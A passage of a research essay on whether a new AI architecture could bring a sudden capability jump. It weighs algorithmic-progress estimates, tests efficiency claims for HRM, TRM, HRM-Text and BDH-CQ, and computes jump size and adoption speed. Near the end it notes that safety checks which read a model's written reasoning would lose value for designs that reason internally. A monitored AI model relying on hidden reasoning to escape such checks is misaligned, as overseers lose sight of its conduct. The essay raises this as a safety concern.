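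The lower estimates are more relevant to a jump at the frontier. The choice of estimate makes a big difference, because a single breakthrough stands out less when methods are already improving quickly. A tenfold gain equals 27 months of ordinary improvement in methods at the 2024 paper's rate, 15 months at 6 times a year and 7 months at 60 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a rate of about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At that central rate, a tenfold gain equals one year of improvement.

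In the benchmark data, the strongest models began improving almost twice as fast around April 2024, going from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year on the fitted scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* connects this with reasoning models, although the first of them came out several months later. If the connection is right, one of the largest changes of method since the transformer led to faster progress rather than a single leap. The test used to detect the acceleration isn't very reliable, since it also reported one in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

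### How much of the gain came from better data

All three estimates count gains from better training data as gains from better methods. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explains most of the improvement, though he sees signs that architecture and training methods have recently begun to contribute more.

Epoch AI finds the argument at least partly convincing. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold each year, the later model's methods would be a million times more efficient. The two designs aren't different enough to explain that. Distillation can greatly reduce training compute without changing how a network learns. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

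Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining model recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent, openly documented model, and the datasets from about 9 billion tokens of pages linked on Reddit to far larger and better-filtered collections. On the simplest reading of their result, which they call naive, data engineering produced most of the progress in those years. The comparison also leaves out the largest architectural change, the move to transformers, because GPT-2 was already a transformer.

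The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement. Gundlach's team trained and tested every model on the same web text, so their experiments couldn't detect gains from better data. In a separate study they cite, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in compute efficiency, while the best new one was reportedly ten times better. Training on data chosen to teach the tested skills raises benchmark scores, which is probably one reason benchmarks show faster progress than loss does.

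If much of the measured progress came from data, architectures have improved more slowly than the headline rates suggest. Byrnes estimates that changes to the learning algorithm since 2018, other than the transformer and the correct choice of its settings, have improved efficiency less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He splits the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips and 8 from better data. He guessed these factors and made them multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible.

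His count also leaves out reinforcement learning because, he argues, it adds abilities rather than efficiency. A commenter on the first version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objected that a small model trained with reinforcement learning can match a much larger one trained without it, which is an efficiency gain by the usual definition. The objection is sound, and it raises the total gain from all methods, but not the gain from architecture.

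Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a higher estimate in a passage that Byrnes quotes. He says leading developers often find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times, and guesses that these combine to about 4 times a year. Byrnes suspects that the estimate partly reflects the work of keeping ever larger groups of chips busy, which is already counted in the growth of compute.

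Byrnes thinks slow progress since the transformer counts in favor of a sudden jump, because it suggests that researchers quickly get close to the best a working idea can do. A new paradigm would then reach nearly its full strength soon after it first worked, without a long series of partial improvements to give warning. The transformer's history only partly fits this view. Researchers took until 2022 to correct the balance between network size and data, although the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large. Byrnes grants that the analogy is weak evidence. He expects his own brain-like paradigm to need so little compute that researchers could correct such mistakes much faster.

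## Testing a claim that a new architecture is more efficient

Since 2025, several small teams have announced architectures that they say match large models with a tiny fraction of the size, data or compute. The headline claims usually compare the new model with published ones, whose developers used different data and training methods. Seven checks help to separate what the architecture gained from what came from elsewhere:

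1. Compare it with an equally tuned baseline. The developer should train a transformer on the same data with the same compute, and put as much work into its settings. Tuning matters a lot, as Kim and colleagues found with weight decay. A claim fails here if most of the gap closes once someone tunes the transformer.
2. Count all the data, including text that larger models wrote. A claim fails if another model did the expensive learning first and the new one mainly copied its answers.
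3. Count all the compute. A small network can reuse its layers many times, go over its data thousands of times or vote over many attempts. A claim fails if the total is no lower than the transformer's.
4. Fit a slope over several sizes of both designs. One small test can overstate a gain or, as the LSTM comparison showed, understate it. A claim fails if the two curves meet as compute grows, and it remains open if the developer has tested only one size.
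5. Test it on more than puzzles. A claim fails if the model can do only the kind of task it practised.
6. Time it on existing chips. A method with ten times fewer operations saves no time if it runs at 3% of a chip's peak speed and a transformer runs at 30%.
7. Let outsiders train it. Sending questions to a company's server can confirm a score, but only training the model again can confirm what the score cost. A claim fails if outsiders follow the recipe and can't get the result.

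### HRM and TRM

Three of the four models below are known mainly for their scores on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. There are 400 public evaluation puzzles, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, keeps others hidden to test claims.

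Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, reported 40.3% on the public puzzles with a network of only 27 million parameters (HRM). OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger reasoning model, scored 34.5%. HRM has two modules, loosely modelled on fast and slow processes in the brain, and works like this:

1. The fast module updates its working state a few times while the slow module's state stays fixed.
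2. The slow module updates once, using the result, and the fast module starts again from there.
3. After a few of these cycles, the network produces an answer and a score for whether to stop.
4. If it continues, it starts another round from its current state. During training, it gets a correction after every round.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested HRM on hidden puzzles and then swapped out its parts. HRM scored 32%, which ARC Prize called impressive for its size, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. But its two-speed design contributed little. An ordinary transformer of the same size, placed in the same training procedure without any tuning, came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's score and used less compute.

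Most of the score came from two other sources. The first was the outer loop in step 4. Allowing a second round raised the score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training with many rounds, which raised the score by over 15 points even when the model answered in one round. The second source was training on the example pairs of the test puzzles. When ARC Prize removed all the other training puzzles, the score fell only from 41% to 31%.

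The network never saw the test answers, so this wasn't cheating, but it does change what the "1,000 examples" in the paper mean. HRM receives a new grid and the puzzle's identification number, without the puzzle's examples, so it has to learn the rule for each number during training. It needs another training run before it can attempt a puzzle whose number it hasn't trained on, whereas a person can solve a new puzzle by looking at it.

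*Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), a separate study, found that the fast module alone performed about as well as the full model. ARC Prize also reports 20 to 34% for CompressARC, which trains on a single puzzle with no outside data. Quite different designs could therefore achieve much of HRM's score.

In response, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified the model in *Less is More*. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces both modules with one two-layer network of 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer and a scratch state, updates the scratch state six times, then the answer, and repeats the cycle. TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

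TRM's size is a poor guide to how much compute its training used. Training took about three days on four H100s, or 288 chip-hours. HRM-Text, a language model with about 140 times as many parameters, took 736 chip-hours. TRM also made 100,000 passes over its training puzzles, with 1,000 variants of each example created by recolouring, rotating, reflecting or shifting the grids.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined a published copy of TRM:

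| Test | Score on the 400 public puzzles |
|---|---|
| Vote over 1,000 variants of each puzzle | 40% |
| One attempt, no voting | 29.25% |
| Voting, with a wrong or blank puzzle number | 0% |

The copy also scored 38.25% after its first recursion step and 40.5% after its last, so the recursion that the model is named for added little at test time.

The evidence on scale is worse for TRM. With four layers instead of two, its accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorise the small training sets, and says researchers still need scaling laws for these models. A sudden jump in capability would require a method that improves with much more compute, and nobody has shown that TRM does.

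Moving the method to text has had mixed results. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2026) adapted TRM to predict one character at a time and compared it with a transformer that used the same number of layer computations. The transformer got 100% of characters right when copying or reversing a string and 80% when adding numbers, while the TRM version got 10 to 12% on all three tasks. However, these models were very small, and the adaptation removed the state that TRM normally carries from round to round. In the HRM-Text experiments, a TRM with 600 million parameters learned language, but it needed about twice as much compute as HRM to reach similar scores.

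### HRM-Text

Sapient Intelligence, the Singapore company behind HRM, applied the design to language in May 2026. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters scored 60.7% on MMLU after training on 40 billion unique tokens for $1,472. The paper says the model used 96 to 432 times less compute and about 100 to 900 times fewer tokens than comparable open models.

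The token figure leaves out repeated passes over some of the text. With those included, the model processed 60 billion tokens, which lowers the range to between 67 and 600 times. That is still a big saving if the architecture produced it.

The paper contains evidence that most of the efficiency gain did not come from the new architecture. Wang's team trained ordinary transformers on the same data with the same compute, and added their changes one at a time. The first was to train the model only on predicting answers, not questions. The second was to let it read each question in both directions instead of only left to right. GSM8K and MATH are tests of school and competition mathematics.

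| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | 1 × 10^21 | 40.6% | 48.4% | 35.4% |
| Transformer, trained on answers only | 1 × 10^21 | 47.7% | 69.8% | 47.0% |
| Transformer, also reading questions both ways | 1 × 10^21 | 53.2% | 75.1% | 48.4% |
| HRM-Text, with both changes | 1 × 10^21 | 60.7% | 84.5% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 162 × 10^21 | 58.0% | 77.7% | 48.0% |
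| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 96 × 10^21 | 59.6% | 38.4% | 24.2% |

When trained with the same data and objective as the new architecture, a plain transformer nearly matches Llama 3.2 in mathematics with 162 times less compute. It trails on MMLU, which tests knowledge more. So the claimed efficiency gain comes largely from the data and the objective, which any developer could use with a transformer.

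The architecture still improved efficiency somewhat. A smaller HRM with 600 million parameters scored 78.4% on GSM8K and 50.3% on MATH with half the compute of the best transformer in the table, which suggests it used compute a little over twice as efficiently. A transformer with 3 billion parameters narrowed the gap on MMLU, reaching 56.7% with about the same compute as HRM-Text. At the rate of improvement that Ho's team measured, doubling efficiency takes about eight months. That would be a good result for a small company, but much less than several years of progress.

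The origin of the instruction-response pairs also matters. The largest source, FLAN, consists of existing language-processing datasets rewritten as instructions, so the model trained on questions similar in form to the benchmarks. The paper labels the answers in several other sources synthetic, meaning that a model wrote them. These sources cover rewritten Wikipedia articles, mathematics, textbook exercises and reasoning problems. The reasoning problems originally included long working, most of it from models trained with RL. Wang's team deleted this working and kept the final responses.

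The paper's sampling limits imply that roughly 12 billion of the 40 billion tokens came from these synthetic sources, assuming documents of average length. The $1,472 doesn't include the cost of training or running the models that wrote the synthetic text. Leaving out that cost doesn't affect the comparison with the transformers in the table, which were trained on the same synthetic text, but it does undermine the comparison with Llama and Gemma.

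Test questions copied into the training data seem to be a smaller problem. The team's contamination check flagged only DROP, a reading test. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 81% on questions with no overlap with its training data and 86% on those that overlapped almost completely.

HRM-Text uses present chips efficiently. Its training took 10^21 operations on 16 H100s over 46 hours, a utilisation of about 38% of peak, which is slightly above the range Epoch AI assumes for large pre-training runs. But each token goes through the network's layers four times, so the model takes about as much computation to run as a transformer four times its size.

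The team tested HRM at only two sizes and left larger models to future work. The larger of the two used about 500,000 times less compute than Grok 4. The Indian Express repeated the savings of 96 to 432 times without the transformer comparison, though it also quoted Sapient's chief executive as saying that HRM-Text is "not yet a plug-and-play ChatGPT replacement". The code is public and one run is cheap, so outsiders can check the claim. The most useful experiment would be to train HRM and a well-tuned transformer at five or six sizes on ordinary web text.

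### BDH-CQ

*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-million-parameter model from the company Pathway that scored 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles (118 of 400, with a 95% interval of 25 to 34%). The best general-purpose models have nearly solved this benchmark. ARC Prize has verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle. Pathway claims that its model costs much less, at $0.0007 per puzzle.

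BDH-CQ reads a new puzzle's examples into a memory of fixed size, then refines an answer over several internal steps without writing out its reasoning. Its important improvement over HRM and TRM is that it needs no puzzle number and no retraining, which makes it much cheaper than either. HRM costs $1.48 per puzzle and TRM costs $1.76. Like a state-space model, BDH-CQ could also ease the shortage of memory chips because its memory is fixed in size.

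The cost comparison is less reliable. Pathway says BDH-CQ is 11 times cheaper than GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model that scored 34.2% on its lowest setting. Pathway got that figure by comparing its own hardware cost with the price OpenAI charges customers. Elsewhere in the paper, Engdahl's team gives a cost of $0.00265 per puzzle for a run with the same score of 118. At that cost, BDH-CQ is only about three times cheaper than Luna.

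A specialist model should be cheaper than a general-purpose one, whatever its architecture. Pathway trained BDH-CQ on ARC-style puzzles, including public collections, program-generated variants and its own private examples, whereas Luna can also write code and answer questions about law. A comparison with a 150-million-parameter transformer trained on the same puzzles would be more informative, but the paper compares the headline score only with models on the public leaderboard.

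Even within ARC-style puzzles, the model's abilities are uneven. In one test, it learned new colour codes from the examples and applied them correctly in all 96 cases. It sorted up to five bars by length almost perfectly, but with eight bars it got 1 of 24 right. On ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles with three test grids each, it solved 78% of the grids but got all three right in only 59% of the puzzles. A solver that had understood the rule should usually get all three. ConceptARC was part of the training data, so it isn't a fresh test.

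The paper describes an independent audit, but the two auditors, from Bielik AI and New York University, are co-authors of the paper and had no access to the model's weights. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that Łukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, says he replicated the results. His statement makes it likely that the score is real. Nobody outside Pathway can check how much training the model took, because the company keeps the exact design and training recipe secret.

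The paper says early experiments found "Transformer-like scaling laws" between 1 billion and 600 billion parameters, but it doesn't show the curves. If the slope is the same as a transformer's, any gain in training efficiency wouldn't grow with the training budget. Live Science reports that Pathway plans to build a 600-billion-parameter model and a full language model, which would be much better tests than the puzzles.

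### Research that saves data by spending compute

Other researchers measure data efficiency directly by fixing the amount of text, allowing unlimited computation, and seeing how low the loss can go. This avoids most of the problems above, because every team trains on the same text and the loss covers all of it.

The experiment by Kim's team, described earlier, is one example. Its largest estimated saving, 5.17 times, relied on ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. According to the team's fitted curves, the saving would persist with more text.

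An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, because every network has to process every token. Kim and colleagues showed that a single student network one-eighth the ensemble's size, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of its benefit. The methods also raised scores on standard benchmarks by 9%. In further training on mathematics text, they needed 17.5 times less data than ordinary further training. This result may matter most in practice, since developers run short of specialised text before they run short of web pages.

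The NanoGPT Slowrun is an open contest on the same problem, with 100 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that, within weeks of the start, an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter networks, totaling 18 billion parameters, matched a standard model trained on ten times as much data (1 billion tokens).

The ensemble needed less data but much more compute. By the 6ND formula, one pass of the ensemble over 100 million tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^19 operations. A compute-optimal transformer for 1 billion tokens would have about 50 million parameters and take 3 × 10^17 operations to train. That one pass uses about 36 times as much compute as training the transformer. The contest's baseline may have had more than 50 million parameters, which would lower this ratio, but each additional pass raises it.

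Entrants to the BabyLM Challenge, who get 10 or 100 million words of training text, can also use more compute to make up for limited data. In 2024, the organisers found that entries with more training compute tended to score higher, and they later limited entrants to ten passes over the text. Some of the best entries also changed the architecture or the training objective, so compute wasn't the only thing that helped.

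These experiments are the most convincing evidence that developers can train a better model on a fixed amount of text. But the methods use more compute, so they wouldn't cause a sudden jump in capability on existing hardware.

Small contests can still lead to gains in compute efficiency. The Muon optimiser, a method for adjusting a network's parameters, came out of a related contest to train a small model as fast as possible. Developers have since used it to train very large models, including Kimi K2.

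### Companies looking for a larger gain

Some new companies are aiming for efficiency gains far larger than twofold or tenfold. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million to build systems that learn more like people. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models, which is roughly the gap in word counts described earlier. It is willing to replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters used to train nearly all neural networks.

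Core Automation, founded by former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, was trying to raise $500 million to $1 billion. Tworek wants models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience after release. The Decoder reports that he left OpenAI because this kind of research was no longer a priority there.

Safe Superintelligence, led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is working towards a single product, a safe system far more capable than people. Sutskever has argued that today's models generalise much worse than people. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, started a company to build world models, which learn from video and other sensory data, instead of mainly from text, to predict how a situation will develop.

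Funding on this scale shows that some investors take the possibility of a better learning method seriously. Flapping Airplanes' number is an estimate of the human advantage in data efficiency, and Core Automation's is a target, so neither company's number is a result that the checks can be applied to yet. Both numbers also concern data, not compute.

The table applies the checks to the five cases with enough published detail.

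| Check | HRM | TRM | HRM-Text | BDH-CQ | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally tuned baseline | An untuned transformer came within about 5 points | Beat HRM on puzzles, but lost to a transformer on small text tasks | Beat transformers on the same data, by a factor of about two in compute | Compared its headline score only with leaderboard models | Passed: the team tuned the ordinary method too |
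| All data counted | Needs the test puzzles' own examples | Needs the test puzzles' own examples | Leaves out the data behind its model-written answers | Includes private examples | Passed: 200 million tokens of web text |
| All compute counted | Used more than the transformer it beat | 288 chip-hours for 7 million parameters | Passed against transformers, but omits the models that wrote the answers | Training recipe is secret | Saves data by using more compute |
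| Slope over several sizes | One main size | More layers made it worse | Two sizes, up to 1 billion parameters | Claimed up to 600 billion parameters, without curves | Four network sizes, up to 1.4 billion parameters |
| Breadth beyond puzzles | Puzzles and mazes only | Mixed results on text | Passed: knowledge, reading and mathematics | Puzzles only | Passed: standard benchmarks also improved |
| Speed on existing chips | $1.48 per puzzle, because it has to retrain | $1.76 per puzzle, for the same reason | Trains at about 38% of peak speed, but runs like a model four times larger | Very cheap per puzzle, though its two cost figures differ | Uses ordinary transformers, but an ensemble is slow to run |
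| Independent replication | ARC Prize roughly reproduced the score | Outsiders reproduced about 40% from a published copy | Public code makes it possible | Outsiders confirmed the score, not the training cost | Q Labs also saved data with ensembles |

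## Calculating the size and speed of the jump

Suppose an architecture passed all seven checks and turned out to need G times less compute than a transformer for the same skill. Developers would then get G times as much out of the chips they already own. One way to judge the size of that jump is to ask how long ordinary progress would take to deliver the same gain. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of g each year, the answer is

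years of progress = ln G / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, squaring the gain only doubles the number of years.

### Years of progress and points on an index

The rate g is the yearly growth in training compute multiplied by the yearly improvement in methods. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, and Ho's team measured a threefold yearly improvement in methods, so g = 15. Using the sixfold improvement from their later benchmark study instead gives g = 30.

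The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) helps translate years of progress into differences between known models. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a method that Ho and colleagues developed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out.

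| Gain (G) | Years at g = 15 | Years at g = 30 | ECI points at g = 15 | Similar step between known models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 12 | GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 24 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 36 | GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 71 | None, since it is about twice the step above |

A tenfold gain falls well short of several years of progress. A thousandfold gain comes close, and a millionfold gain clearly qualifies.

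The same rise in points can change some benchmark scores much more than others. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, so a 12-point rise can take a model from failing most of one benchmark to passing most of it, but barely change its score on another that is much too easy or much too hard for it.

Meta's Llama models provide a rough check on the table's figure of 12 points per tenfold gain, because Meta trained the models within each generation on about the same amount of text. The Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters used ten times the compute of the one with 7 billion and scored 15 points higher. The largest Llama 3.1 model used about 50 times the compute of the smallest and scored 14 points higher, or 8 points per tenfold increase. The table's figure lies between these two results. The fall from 15 points to 8 may mean that returns shrink as models improve, in which case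 a large gain would add fewer points than the table shows, but each score is uncertain by several points.

### Why the yearly rate is uncertain

Nobody outside the leading developers knows g for 2026 models, because the companies publish little about their training. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve by a factor of 2 to 50 each year, which puts g between 10 and 250. A thousandfold gain equals three years of progress if g is 10, and 15 months if g is 250.

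Developers' announcements suggest that the rate is still high. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scored 5.2 points higher on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. These are the company's own figures, and they concern the cost of running a model rather than training one, but threefold savings are evidently common.

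The same discovery would be a larger jump relative to the trend if spending on hardware had stalled. Physical compute would then grow only through better chips, by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and a threefold yearly improvement in methods would bring g to 4.8. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would equal 4.4 years of progress.

Past rates include gains from new architectures, so they overstate how fast methods improve without one. Based on figures from Gundlach and colleagues, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for about 72% of the improvement in methods on a logarithmic scale. Without that switch, a threefold yearly improvement shrinks to about 1.4 times, g falls to 6.8, and a thousandfold gain equals 3.6 years of progress. If the transformer's share is 20%, as Ho's team estimated, g falls only to 12.

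Multiplying the two parts of g assumes they are independent. Gundlach's team argue that rising compute budgets may explain most of the measured improvement in methods. If they are right, a stall in spending would slow progress in methods as well.

The same amount of effective compute may not produce the same capability in a new paradigm. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, although Epoch's researchers think it took less compute to train, so a prediction based on training compute would have been far off. Such predictions could be even less accurate for a new kind of learner. It might match a transformer at predicting text but do worse on benchmarks, or it might be much better at something few benchmarks test, such as learning a job over several weeks.

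### Gains in data, in compute or in both

The table above assumes that a developer can use the whole gain, but that depends on the supply of text. The one-gigawatt site described earlier could perform about 3.8 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, which requires about 110 trillion tokens. The effective stock of public text is about 400 trillion tokens.

**A gain in compute only.** Suppose the new architecture needs 100 times less compute but just as much data. The calculation then goes as follows:

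1. The site's effective compute rises to 3.8 × 10^29 FLOP.
2. The best amount of text grows with roughly the square root of compute, so it rises tenfold to 1,100 trillion tokens.
3. Only 400 trillion exist, so the developer trains a larger network on those instead. The refitted scaling law gives the resulting loss.
4. With unlimited text, the developer could have reached the same loss with about 80 times the original compute. The usable gain is therefore 80 rather than 100.

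| Gain in compute | Text the run would need | Usable gain with 400 trillion tokens | Years of progress at g = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 360 trillion tokens | 10 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1,100 trillion tokens | About 80 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3,600 trillion tokens | About 280 | 2.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 110,000 trillion tokens | About 900 | 2.5 |

At this site, a gain in compute efficiency can't be worth more than a factor of about 1,000, however large it is, because the error from limited text remains. A millionfold gain in compute efficiency alone would bring two and a half years of progress instead of five. Training would also reach the data limit sooner. With a hundredfold gain, a run the size of Grok 4's could already use the whole stock of text.

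These runs are far outside the range of the fit, so the numbers are rough. The limit also matters much less for RL, where cheaper compute means more training examples.

**A method that needed a tenth of the text but the same compute** would add almost nothing to pre-training today, since the site's 110 trillion tokens are within the stock of available text. For larger runs, the same calculation shows it would help as much as multiplying compute by 1.1 at 2 × 10^29 FLOP, by 2.5 at 2 × 10^30 and by about 10 at 2 × 10^31. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, developers would reach those sizes in late 2029, mid-2031 and early 2033.

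The gain would come sooner in fields where data is already short. A robotics model would learn as much from the 3,500 hours in the largest open collection of robot demonstrations as it would now from 35,000 hours. A few recordings of an experienced analyst at work might be enough to train a model on a company's own procedures. Robots and office software could improve quickly while the best chatbots kept improving at their usual rate, and the ECI might barely reflect the change.

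To get the full benefit of a thousandfold gain in compute efficiency, the architecture would also need to learn as much from about nine times less text. For a millionfold gain, it would need to do so from nearly 300 times less. People learn language from about 220,000 times less text than the largest models, so an architecture with even a small part of that advantage would not run out of text. A brain-like learner that also saved compute could therefore cause a much larger jump than a transformer that only saved compute.

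### How many copies existing chips could run

If the architecture also needs only 1/G as much compute to run, existing chips can run G times as many copies at a given level of skill. The starting number is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's inference compute could support about 7 million digital workers. If each one instead needs 10^15 FLOP per second, the middle estimate for a human brain, the number falls to about 100,000. A tenfold reduction in compute per worker would raise these figures to 70 million and 1 million. Epoch warns that present systems can't do everything a human worker does, so the 7 million digital workers don't correspond to 7 million jobs.

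The more a developer uses the gain to improve the model, the fewer extra copies it can run. With ten times the effective compute, the best network is about three times as large, so each copy costs about three times as much to run. The developer could run ten times as many copies of a model as good as the old one, or about three times as many copies of a better one.

Memory requirements could reduce the number of copies much further. Today, thousands of users can share one set of parameters because the model doesn't change while it serves them. If each copy kept learning from its own experience, as some proponents of new paradigms want, each would need to store its own changes. In the worst case, a learner with 100 trillion separately stored connections would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s. The 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could then run only about 10,000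 to 13,000 copies, despite having enough computing speed for millions.

### From a demonstration to a frontier model

A developer that sees a promising small result would first need time to find out whether the gain lasts at larger scale. Chips aren't the main obstacle, because 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 25% of their 16-bit peak would finish a run of 10^23 FLOP in about an hour and one of 10^25 in about five days. Researchers would need longer to find good settings at each size and to work out whether a disappointing result comes from the idea or from a bug. Meanwhile, engineers would have to write the low-level programs that carry out the new operations on a chip, and then get the design to run on hundreds of thousands of chips together.

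Some ideas fail at this stage because they don't suit the available hardware. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) calls it a hardware lottery when a research idea wins because it fits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, which lost for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the late 1980s, but the ordinary processors of the time were bad at multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a neural network does. Progress came in the 2000s, when researchers began using graphics processors, originally developed for video games and animation. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

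Existing chips could again hold back a promising design. Hooker describes capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips. When she wrote, developing a new chip typically took two to three years and cost $30 to $80 million, and chip makers want a use that will last more than three years. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the warning to language models. Text diffusion models and other rivals to transformers may look worse than they are as makers tune their chips to transformers.

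An architecture that needed new chips couldn't cause a sudden jump on existing ones. But researchers do their early experiments on the chips they have, so an idea that impresses them usually works on existing chips already. The hardware lottery therefore makes it less likely that anyone notices a radically different method, but has less effect on how long developers would take to adopt one they had noticed.

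The full training run would come next and take about 100 days at the scale calculated above, followed by RL and safety testing. Efficiency does little to shorten safety testing. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a model from its more powerful Mythos class that it had made safe for general use, and later suspended access for a time. Safety concerns can also halt training. *Path to Astra* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused RL training meant for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned RL run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the same month, reports that the company paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press.

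These pauses concerned the behaviour of AI agents and the security around them, so cheaper training wouldn't have ended them sooner. A new architecture could make such pauses longer, because some safety checks rely on reading the reasoning a model writes out. Those checks would be of little use with a design like BDH-CQ, which reasons internally.

### How long adoption took before

Developers took five years to get from the transformer (2017) to ChatGPT (2022), with GPT-2 and GPT-3 in between. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog essay, points out that they spent most of that time scaling up. It argues that now that the data centres exist, a laboratory willing to bet on a new paradigm could quickly supply all the compute it needs.

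Reasoning models spread much faster. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the stronger o1 on 17 December. DeepSeek-R1 followed on 20 January 2025, about four months after o1-preview. It scored 4 points higher than o1-preview on the ECI and 3 points lower than o1. Google released a reasoning model the next day, and Anthropic released one in February. In its trend analysis, Epoch AI treats every model released after GPT-4.5 (27 February 2025) as a reasoning model.

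Those months are counted from the first release, and OpenAI had been working on the method for some time before that. Developers could also add reasoning to transformers they had already trained, using existing software. A new architecture would require new pre-training and new software, so it should take longer than reasoning models did, but much less than the five years the transformer took. A range of six months to two years seems reasonable. The stock of chips would keep growing during that time, which would partly make up for the delay.

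If a gain worth Y years of progress arrives over T years of adoption, progress during that time runs at 1 + Y/T times its ordinary rate. At g = 15, that gives:

| Gain | Adopted over 6 months | Adopted over 1 year | Adopted over 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 times the ordinary rate | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 100 | 4.4 times | 2.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 1,000 | 6.1 times | 3.6 times | 2.3 times |
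| 1,000,000 | 11 times | 6.1 times | 3.6 times |

For comparison, the reasoning model o1 scored 143 on the ECI in mid-December 2024, while extending the trend of non-reasoning models gives about 134. This put o1 roughly 16 months ahead of the old trend, three months after o1-preview came out. Progress then continued at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The size of the acceleration depends on the measure, however. Epoch AI also reports a speed-up of only 40% in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The most important change of method in recent years therefore brought more than a year of progress at once, followed by faster progress, which is noticeable but less than several years of progress within months.

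*New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts even less of a break from the existing trend. It argues that leading laboratories won't risk switching to something else as long as language models keep improving with scale. If scaling stops working, it predicts that they will spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have, and that progress will then continue from where it left off at about the same rate.

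That would be true if developers switched when the new method was about as good as the old one. In the worked example of two designs with different slopes, the new method catches up at 10^18 FLOP, and the gain then builds gradually as budgets grow. If nobody tried the new method until its curve was far ahead, developers would get the whole gain at once. The search for alternatives also doesn't have to wait for scaling to stop, since some investors are already funding it, as with the $180 million for Flapping Airplanes.

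### Who would benefit from cheaper training

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that all developers, including those with the largest budgets, can train a better model for the same money.

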